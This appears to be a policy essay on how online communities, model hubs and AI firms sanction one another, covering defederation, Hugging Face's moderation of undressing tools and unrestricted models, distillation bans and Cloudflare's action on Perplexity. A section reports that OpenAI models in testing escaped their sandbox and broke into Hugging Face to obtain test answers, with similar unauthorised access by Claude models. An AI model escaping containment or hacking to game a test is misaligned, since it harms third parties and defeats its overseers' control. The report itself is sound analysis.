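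Some groups agree on the offence and know who committed it, but don't impose a penalty because it would hurt their own members too much. Two of the moderators interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* wanted to block mastodon.social because they thought its moderation was poor, but blocking it would have cut their users off from an enormous number of people. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), an early model of exclusion, shows that if the remaining members would rather keep the group large, expelling an offender hurts them too, so the offender may not believe the threat. Expulsion can still sustain cooperation in the model, but only if members are willing to carry it out.

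The losses are also very unequal. The humancode.us post *Defederation doesn't work against large instances* (2025) imagines a badly run server with 7% of the fediverse's users, most of them ordinary people. If a server with 0.1% of users blocks it, the small server's users lose contact with 7% of the network, while the large server's users lose contact with 0.1% and may never notice. The post concludes that the threat of blocking has no force unless other large servers join in, and suggests that limiting the large server may work better than suspending it.

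In the ten-supplier model, a larger target is harder to sanction because acting costs more, for example 7 instead of 2, and each block does less harm. Small hosts that depend on one dominant model hub would face both problems if the hub began to ignore their safety norms.

The fediverse's largest attempt to overcome this problem targeted Meta, the owner of Facebook. In June 2023, shortly before Meta launched its social network Threads, administrators began to sign the Anti-Meta Fedi Pact, a promise to block any server Meta connected to the fediverse. Hundreds signed. The pledge helped administrators coordinate because they could see who else had promised to act. Many also distrusted Meta enough to block it whatever others did.

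The boycott didn't stop Meta from connecting Threads to the fediverse. Threads gained more than 100 million accounts within a week of its launch in July 2023, several times as many as the whole fediverse had. Meta began testing the connection that December and offered it to many more users in 2024. Mastodon.social, whose participation in the boycott would have mattered most, chose not to block Threads. Even a complete boycott would have harmed Meta little, because Threads could grow without the fediverse.

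The pledge did more for administrators who only wanted to keep Meta away from their users, because blocking Threads separates a server's users from it even if Meta changes nothing. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, 40 of the 169 Mastodon servers that gave reasons for their blocks cited Facebook or Meta, more than cited racism or transphobia, though some of those 40 may not have signed the pledge.

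### AI agents that watch one another

Companies now run teams of AI agents that could, in principle, sanction each other as people do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave language models a version of the game in which players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Some conventional models kept cooperation high. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often did worse. Those models are old by late 2026 standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current ones would behave, but it suggests that more capable reasoning won't necessarily make an agent willing to give something up for its group.

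Misconduct might also spread through a team faster than its members correct it. If one agent rejects a teammate's cheat, the cheater may lose only the reward for that attempt, while every agent that sees the exchange could learn that the cheat exists. Rejecting a cheat without a further penalty might therefore give little protection.

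## What have model hubs done about models that break their rules?

A large model hub can take down a model without waiting for others to act. Hugging Face, the largest hub, has this power over about three million models. In the cases that researchers and journalists have documented, it has used the power unevenly, and copies of removed models have often remained available.

### From a warning label to a closed account

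Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025 and was still in place in October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. The policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, all sexual content involving minors, and models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that someone could use it to produce child abuse material or pro-terror material. A model that looks harmless can still produce prohibited images on request, so a hub, unlike an ordinary file-sharing site, has to consider what people might do with a file as well as what it contains.

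The table lists the hub's main powers, starting with the mildest. Most are from the policy's list of enforcement actions, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Gated access is from Hugging Face's 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, which also explains how the warning label works.

| Measure | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for changes | The uploader learns what staff object to | Everything, until the uploader acts |
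| "Not for all audiences" label | Visitors see a warning before the page | Anyone can click past it or turn such warnings off |
| Lower ranking | Fewer people come across the model in feeds and trending lists | Anyone with the link can still download it |
| Gated access | People must accept conditions to get the files | Anyone the uploader lets in can download them |
| Removal or disabled access | Nobody can get the files from the hub | Earlier copies still work |
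| Suspended or closed account | The uploader loses everything the account hosts | Earlier copies still work, and the uploader can publish elsewhere |

Staff can also restrict interactions on the site. The milder measures need the uploader's cooperation. For example, according to the 2023 newsletter, the hub asks owners to gate a risky model or make it private, and disables access if necessary.

The policy has a range of penalties but doesn't specify when each applies. ConductAtlas points out that the policy sets no notice period, no criteria for escalation and no deadline for resolving a complaint about a decision. A user who disagrees with a decision can write to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body, and EU law separately requires platforms to give reasons for many such decisions. The policy falls short of Ostrom's graduated sanctions because an uploader can't tell from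 it whether a second offence will bring a label or a closed account.

A user's report on a model opens a public discussion on the hub, and according to the newsletter, the model's owner should make a reasonable effort to respond. Staff also receive private reports. After one of these, a staff member, no-mad, flagged a web application in *Illegal or restricted content* because its gallery contained prohibited images. The owner could still edit the page, which, according to the notice, would be reinstated once the owner had removed the images or added safeguards. In another case, after receiving several reports, no-mad asked the owner for safeguards and warned of further action if nothing changed. The moderators at Wandering Shop deal with other servers in a similar way, but the hub's staff know how to reach the owner and can switch off the page themselves.

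Automated checks cover the narrower problem of malicious code. An outside company scans models on Hugging Face for it, and users can see the results before they download anything, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects the downloader's computer, but a model that writes malware for anyone who asks can still pass it.

### Image tools that undress people

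Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small web applications that let people run a model in their browser, usually for free and without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examines whether people could use Spaces to make sexual images of others without their consent.

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for prohibited content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The researchers then asked each of the models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. Seven complied with a single plain request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people,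 report finds* (Stan, 2026) says that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which looked ordinary and didn't advertise sexual content. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classified these, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

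About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. That is roughly 650 requests, or three in every five that the Spaces received. Women were the targets of 95% of these. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or around 50 in a week, concerned minors. Recognisable people such as celebrities accounted for only 3.6% of requests, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people pictured were real.

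It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because openly sexual Spaces would attract more such requests. But to protect privacy they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they counted requests rather than people, and someone who got an error message may well have reworded the request and tried several times. People refused by Gemini or ChatGPT also have more reason to look for a tool on Hugging Face than people who want to remove a background. The figure is good evidence that the misuse is common on Spaces like these, but it can't show what share of the hub's users take part.

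Hugging Face had the findings before publication. According to Senator Margaret Hassan's letter for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the company acknowledged to *WIRED* magazine that there was a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on this. It also said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

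The hub could set a narrow rule, such as requiring any Space that edits photographs of people to check its output, though the second reply may be right about the whole platform, where the owners of 1.5 million Spaces write their own code. The few Spaces that had a safeguard typically used a ready-made program that examines each image before the user sees it. Many Spaces also run on Hugging Face's own machines, so the hub can stop them immediately, which it can't do to a downloaded model. The hub has the most power over these Spaces, but the audit found very little sign of that power in the code.

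Hassan asked how many of these tools the company had identified and removed, and wanted an answer by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police's reporting service for illegal content. The European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI systems that create such images, due to start on 2 December 2026. Sanctions between peers matter less for this norm than for others because governments have begun to enforce it.

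### One model removed, similar ones left

Governments and Hugging Face have both been slower to decide what to do about language models without safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. That was about 0.2% of the models on the site. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it leaves out models whose uploaders didn't mention the change, and it may include many versions of the same model.

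Hugging Face prohibits models designed for attacks, but removing a model's safeguards does not by itself break its rules. In early October the company took down one model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still offered several models described as unrestricted. One was another modified version of the same underlying model, and anyone who accepted some conditions could get its files. Models from other uploaders also remained, although their descriptions mentioned offensive cybersecurity. The creators of one claimed that tests had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the rest.

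Without an explanation, other uploaders can't tell what the offence was. If it was the marketing, they can comply by rewording their descriptions without changing their models. If it was the model's capabilities, the company should have removed similar models too. The company may also have received a complaint about only that model.

Explaining a removal helps only if the hub applies the same reason to everyone. Hugging Face earlier removed models that imitated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder gave reasons for one removal, including that the site's terms forbid impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site kept models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, then the US president.

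GitHub, by contrast, prohibits content that directly supports an unlawful attack already causing technical harm, with an exception for tools that had a legitimate use before the abuse. Moderators can check for such harm more easily than they can judge a designer's intentions, but GitHub may have to wait until somebody has been attacked before it can act.

The argument for hosting unrestricted models is that removing refusals doesn't make a model a weapon. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software to remove safeguards he regards as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that a model without them is just an "answering machine". In its 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face argues more broadly that openness lets many people examine AI systems for possible harms and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. It concedes that openness also means less control over risk.

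Determined criminals can also remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but thinks it matters when a popular site offers everyone copies with the safeguards already removed. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt torn.

The balance also changes as open-weight models improve, because refusals matter more when a model can do more damage. Stokel-Walker cites tests that Anthropic published in September 2026 on GLM-5.3, the open-weight model behind several of these modified versions. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

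The case for hosting seems reasonable for a general model that novelists and security researchers use, but weak for one whose publisher advertises it for ransomware. A hub could remove models advertised for attacks without settling the argument about general ones. Fenmoor's model would probably stay up under such a rule, since the company doesn't market it for attacks.

### What happened to Civitai's removed models

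The clearest case of displacement is Civitai's ban on models of real people. 404 Media had reported that such models were being used to make nonconsensual pornography. In May 2025, Civitai said payment processors were forcing it to change its rules, and it announced the ban later that month.

Civitai gave the original uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before it removed the files. Some users were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they sped up after the announcement. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to people who had not broken any rule before, but here it also gave the archivists time to finish copying.

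The models had gone to Hugging Face, which *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes, along with Civitai, as one of the largest open model repositories. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, so it had grounds to refuse models meant to produce it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models after the journalists sent it links. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of the uploaders it had identified still seemed to have their accounts, although some or all of their content was gone.

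The ban did stop people from running these models on Civitai's own machines. An archived file is useful only to someone who can find it and run it somewhere else, and casual users may not have bothered. The number of files that reappeared therefore doesn't show how many people went on using them. To measure displacement properly, a researcher would need to compare how many images people made with these models before and after the ban, which is hard because much of that activity now happens on private computers.

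The payment companies influenced Civitai's rules more than a single complaint about a model could have, because Civitai needed them for all its sales. They had no such influence over Hugging Face in this case. A model of a celebrity that Civitai would no longer list could still stay on Hugging Face until somebody there noticed it.

### Do other hubs learn of a removal?

Civitai's ban did not automatically carry over to Hugging Face. Another hub that wanted to follow Hugging Face's decisions would have to piece them together from its public discussions of reported models and its page of takedown notices. The notices give the complainant's side, and the other hub could not see private reports.

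Hubs could also share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the files they remove. Identical files have the same hash, so a hub could recognise an exact copy without judging it again. The method fails if someone has altered the file even slightly, as people often do for legitimate reasons when they convert a model to another format. Hubs would also copy one another's mistakes, as servers do when they share a blocklist.

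AI Horde is a network of volunteers who run models on their own computers for strangers. Its founder also built Fediseer, which leaves each server to decide whom to block. AI Horde instead has a central service that passes every request to one of the volunteers' machines, and its moderators can pause a machine so that it receives no more requests. One decision can thus exclude a bad operator from the whole network. New operators also have to build up a record of completed work before they gain trusted status, which makes it less attractive to return under a new name. A paused operator keeps the computer and the models and can offer them elsewhere.

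### What Nvidia's purchase would change

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The deal has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (4 December 2026) reports that regulators still have to clear it.

Hugging Face was not wholly independent before the acquisition, since Google, Amazon and Nvidia were all among its investors by 2025. But an owner can overrule the staff who decide whether to remove a model, and a minority investor usually can't. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips, but makes no comparable promise about who will make moderation decisions.

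Two conflicts of interest seem likely. Nvidia says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, so the hub would have to judge complaints about models from both its owner and its owner's competitors. Nvidia also earns money when people run models, whoever made them, so it may not want popular ones removed. But moderation on this scale is expensive, and Hugging Face had annualised revenue of only $150 million, according to Techzine's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. Huang also lists safety among the things Nvidia's engineers could help improve. With more resources, the hub might catch more violations but judge some of them less impartially.

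Common ownership of a hub and a chip maker would mainly affect how to count refusals in a collective sanction. If both refuse a deployer, they have made one judgement, just as two blocklists that copy the same source amount to one opinion. Cloud companies' refusals may not be independent either, because many of them buy chips from Nvidia and may hesitate to contradict a supplier they depend on.

Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* reports that the payment company Stripe also agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many open-weight models, for $7.5 billion. If one company owned both Fenmoor's payment processor and its routing service, Fenmoor would have nine suppliers to persuade instead of ten, and that company could cut off Fenmoor's income and many of its customers on the same day.

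## When have AI developers and web operators sanctioned one another?

Model hubs mostly discipline uploaders far smaller than themselves. Developers and web companies have sometimes acted against firms closer to their own size, usually to protect their products or their customers' content. The table compares three of these cases and a fourth in which one might have expected a penalty.

| Case | Norm at issue | What the target lost | Who else joined | Change in conduct |
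|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Don't use a supplier's model to build a rival to it | API access, perhaps with an exception for safety tests | None reported | The use stopped because the access did |
| US developers and three Chinese laboratories, 2026 | The same | Accounts, once a developer detects them | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share information | New accounts replaced the banned ones |
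| Cloudflare and Perplexity, 2025 | Crawlers say who they are and obey a site's instructions | Verified status, and pages on sites that block it | Websites that use Cloudflare's blocking rules | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, 2026 | Keep dangerous tests contained | Nothing that either company announced | Other companies asked for more information | OpenAI tightened its own controls |

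### Anthropic cuts off a competitor

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had ended OpenAI's API access to Claude. The norm at issue was a contract term in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product, including training a competing model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which summarises reporting by *WIRED*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and the handling of requests about child abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Anthropic also complained that OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5.

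The two companies described this differently. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's view that it had used the access for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify. The exception is important because a developer can learn about safety by comparing how rival models answer a question about self-harm. If the supplier alone decides which tests qualify, a rule against building competitors can also stop such comparisons.

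Anthropic's motive looks largely commercial. GPT-5 was about to challenge Claude in programming, where Anthropic had the lead. In June Anthropic had also withdrawn most Claude access from Windsurf, a programming tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, mentioned a shortage of computing power but also said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Neither reason concerned Windsurf's conduct. Windsurf's users lost out even though OpenAI never bought the company.

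Other suppliers had little reason to join in, since OpenAI's testing of Claude had not affected them. OpenAI said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, and noted that it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return. The cut-off ended the use that Anthropic objected to, at least through OpenAI's own accounts. GPT-5 was nearly ready by then, so the cut-off probably did little to delay it. The cut-off also isn't evidence that OpenAI came to accept Anthropic's reading of the rule.

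### Shared warnings about copied models

Six months later Anthropic enforced the same rule against other laboratories, this time with help from its competitors. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and developers often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek.

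Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI and Google had reported similar copying. Both companies and Anthropic considered it a breach of contract because the purpose was to train competing models. Anthropic gave other laboratories and cloud companies technical details that could help them recognise the same customers. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

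This comes close to a collective sanction. A laboratory that loses its Claude accounts will find it harder to move to a rival's model if the rival can recognise its payment details and network addresses. But the companies have described only sharing information, and each decides for itself whom to ban.

The bans did not stop the copying. The laboratories bought access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Across all three campaigns, the average account made only about 670 exchanges:

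16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670

Closing one account therefore hindered the copier very little. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic also had no legitimate business to withdraw from these laboratories, because it does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. They were already excluded and could not have regained access by behaving better. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient and that governments should step in.

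The companies give a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. That concern is reasonable, especially if the copier then releases the weights. But the contract term would also forbid copying by a laboratory that added excellent safeguards of its own, so it protects the developers' business whether or not the copy is dangerous. This helps explain why rivals cooperated, since each was losing something to the same offenders, while Fenmoor's suppliers could ignore harm to strangers.

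Outsiders also can't verify much of the evidence. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and information attached to the requests, sometimes with confirmation from other companies. It can't publish most of this without exposing customers' data or teaching copiers how to hide. A wrongly accused laboratory would struggle to prove its innocence.

### Cloudflare delists Perplexity

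Cloudflare published much better evidence when it acted against Perplexity, a company whose AI system searches the web to answer questions. Cloudflare runs a network that delivers websites and protects them from attacks. Some of its customers had asked Perplexity not to crawl their sites and had also blocked its crawlers, yet Perplexity still seemed able to read their pages.

For decades, websites have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors, called crawlers, should leave alone. The file can't block a crawler, so the norm depends on operators identifying their crawlers and complying with the file.

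Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare tested the complaint in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, added a robots.txt file barring all automated visitors, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details of their content. When a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, the company's requests began to arrive from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, using network addresses Perplexity had not listed as its own. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million disguised ones. By that count, between a tenth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests were disguised.

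In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, which is for crawlers that follow Cloudflare's rules. It also updated the blocking rule its customers use against AI crawlers to recognise Perplexity's disguised crawler. Website owners who had already switched on that blocking rule joined the sanction automatically, as subscribers to a shared blocklist do. They had chosen to block AI crawlers in general, but Cloudflare decided which traffic counted as an AI crawler.

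Perplexity disputed both the facts and the norm. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, a copy of an article in *The Verge*, quotes the company as saying that its agents fetch a page only when a user's request calls for it. Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a browser service that Perplexity uses only "occasionally".

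If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's traffic figures are far too high, but that would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on the test sites. Its other defence, that it visits pages at users' request, does fit the test, because Cloudflare's researchers had asked about those sites themselves. People can reasonably disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to a program that fetches one page for one person. However, when the researchers ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose agent also visits pages for users, it stopped both when robots.txt disallowed access and when they replaced that instruction with a block page. An agent can evidently follow the norm, and a company that thinks the norm shouldn't apply to it can say so without disguising its traffic.

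Cloudflare also had a commercial interest. It sells tools for managing automated traffic, and the month before, it had started letting websites charge AI companies for crawling. But its customers had complained, and blocking the crawler protected them directly, so Cloudflare was more like a fediverse administrator than a cloud company asked to drop Fenmoor.

The sanction made Perplexity's answers less specific, because when Cloudflare successfully blocked the disguised crawler, Perplexity had to piece together an answer from other websites. Corral and colleagues expected Perplexity's methods to change as soon as they published, but their tests can't distinguish a crawler that now follows websites' instructions from one with a better disguise. Their announcement links to Cloudflare's general policy for verified bots but sets no particular conditions for putting Perplexity back on the list.

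Cloudflare also reported that over 2.5 million websites had used its tools to refuse all AI training. Together these refusals may matter more to AI companies than the action against Perplexity, but they don't penalise bad conduct, because they apply to honest and dishonest crawlers alike. Some may even favour dishonest crawlers, since a site that relies on robots.txt alone keeps out only the crawlers that obey it.

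### A break-in without a boycott

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The attack did far more damage than Perplexity's crawler had. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, replaced the credentials and told the police. It didn't yet know which model the agent had used, so it didn't know whom to sanction.

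Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on hacking problems, with some of their safeguards turned off. The test environment was supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They worked out that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in to get them. OpenAI was not offering the research model to anyone, but it had put the system into use, and other people bore the consequences.

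After learning that OpenAI was responsible, Hugging Face asked it for help. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and requested $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. According to TechSpot, he also wanted complete records of what the models had done, so that researchers would not have to rely on a company's summary. TechSpot adds that he was not suing. OpenAI's announcement includes Delangue's thanks for its collaboration and does not mention any limit on OpenAI's account or models on Hugging Face.

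Hugging Face had practical reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller use of its models. If Hugging Face had cut ties, it would have lost that access and perhaps the records.

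Other companies pressed OpenAI but did not shun it. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first public demands on 24 July. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed report with OpenAI's short update. By then, much of the industry was worried about a possible ban on open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others urged the US government not to impose one. OpenAI added its name after the letter came out. The letter wasn't about OpenAI's conduct, but companies that meant to isolate OpenAI would probably not have welcomed its signature that week.

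Some of OpenAI's peers were also in a poor position to punish it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists disclosures by other AI companies too. A boycott of OpenAI in July might have made those companies less willing to look for such incidents or report them.

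OpenAI did change its conduct. It deactivated the research model, restricted access to it, and accepted slower research while it repaired its systems. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine the models' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a technical report and a separate report by METR. The plan in the technical report includes tighter network protections and closer monitoring of models' reasoning.

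Peer pressure probably explains little of this. OpenAI had announced stricter controls and promised to share its findings on 21 July, three days before the executives' demands, though the demands may have made its reports fuller or faster. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that the bad publicity cost OpenAI millions, but no peer had set that amount or could have lifted it in return for reform.

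Hugging Face was not the only victim. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September the company had told dozens of outside parties about misconduct by its models, including bypassed access controls and unwanted posts on other people's websites. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July break-in the most severe case of its kind. The company's published summaries of the other incidents omit names, which protects the victims but makes it harder for them to find one another and respond together.

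The case fits the view that a firm can be too large and too useful for its peers to punish, but it doesn't prove it. OpenAI had not intended the attack, admitted responsibility and worked with the victim, which would favour leniency for a company of any size. A better test would be a powerful laboratory that denied a well-documented breach or kept repeating it. Another useful comparison would be how Hugging Face would have treated a six-person company whose agents had done the same thing, since that company would have had no valuable models to offer in compensation.

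### What happens to a laboratory that breaks its word

Peers might find it easier to sanction one another if they had agreed on penalties beforehand. The leading laboratories have made several joint promises, but the public descriptions include no penalties.

The Frontier Model Forum is the most obvious place to look, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to it. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. The page lists no consequences for a member that later stops meeting these conditions, and no procedure for suspension or expulsion. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies supply the operating board and fund the organisation through their fees. A member's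 competitors would therefore decide whether to expel it, and the Forum would lose one of its funders if they did.

The Forum's members also signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says it covers weaknesses in models, threats from people who try to misuse or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The full text is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders don't know whether or how the members would enforce it. A confidential penalty is possible, but it would do little to reassure the public or warn other companies.

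Members have found the arrangement useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have shared methods of bypassing models' safeguards and better safety procedures, and that the Forum wants to try sharing with developers outside its membership. The Forum has also helped members detect copying by Chinese competitors. Its public record shows no comparable effort directed at a member, and none of its listed publications has a title about disciplining members.

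At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, members of the Forum signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to develop and publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Longterm Wiki mentions no penalty for missing the deadline, but this is weak evidence that the commitments had none, since a secondhand summary could omit it. The deadline does at least let outsiders see who has published nothing, which a general promise to act responsibly would not.

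The latest promises came in September 2026, after the break-in, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its most capable models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' account, none of them named a penalty for a company that speeds up again or shuts out its evaluators.

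Many peer sanctions are difficult to apply because broken promises are hard to detect. Permanent access would make detection easier, but a detected breach would still need to have consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that explaining a decision doesn't provide accountability unless the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. They propose that laboratories first publish who has the authority to stop a system, and later sign contracts that give an outsider that authority, which today's evaluators lack.

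## How have peer sanctions worked in email, web security and hazardous industries?

In 1989 the American chemical industry jointly promised to operate more safely, but like the AI laboratories, it had no penalty it was ready to use. Email administrators, browser makers and nuclear power companies have put more pressure on their peers, with very different results.

### Email blocklists

Before a mail server accepts a message, it can check the sending computer's numerical internet address against a blocklist. It reverses the numbers in the address, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result in the domain name system, the directory that browsers use to find websites. If the directory returns an answer, the address is on the list. The server's owner decides whether to reject the message, file it as spam or treat the listing as one warning sign among several. The check takes a fraction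 of a second, so even a small provider can easily use someone else's research.

The first widely used blocklist began when an engineer, Paul Vixie, stopped accepting mail from a bulk mailer called Cyber Promotions and other administrators did the same. It became the Realtime Blackhole List, run by an organisation called MAPS. The list covered spammers and also internet providers that hosted spammers' websites or let strangers send mail through their servers (Post, 2000, *What Larry Doesn't Get*). The Berkman Center's *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, the notes of a 1999 Harvard class that Vixie attended, reports that MAPS added about 80 spammers a week and removed about half as many. Some of those removed had probably stopped spamming, but others may have moved to new addresses and no longer needed the old ones.

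The law professors David Post and Lawrence Lessig disagreed about the list. Lessig called its supporters "vigilantes" and thought that decisions about how the internet works should come from a collective process in which people can dissent without punishment. Post defended the list, replying that a network's rules can develop from many separate choices, as the English language does without a ministry planning it. Providers joined the boycott voluntarily. Post also told the Harvard class that shunning is milder than the law, under which a spammer can lose property or go to jail.

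MIT's network manager objected that providers make this choice for their customers, who may have only one broadband company available. MIT had trouble with ORBS, an automated list that added insecure mail servers without notice. MIT usually got off the list quickly, and some companies made an exception for it, which the notes call "Justice for the Mighty". An unknown provider could not expect the same treatment. Anyone could look up a single address on Vixie's list, but people had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the whole list. Most of the law students in the class thought that private boycott lists were not accountable enough.

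MAPS also put pressure on offenders through their neighbours. In December 2000 a post in Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware* complained that MAPS had listed a whole block of addresses at the hosting company Media3 because some of its customers sold software for bulk email. The block included Peacefire, a youth group that had nothing to do with spam. Graham (2005), in *The Destiny of Blacklists*, accuses MAPS of knowingly listing servers that sent no spam to force their owners to act. Blocking innocent customers is unfair, but it also strengthens the sanction, because those customers complain to the host.

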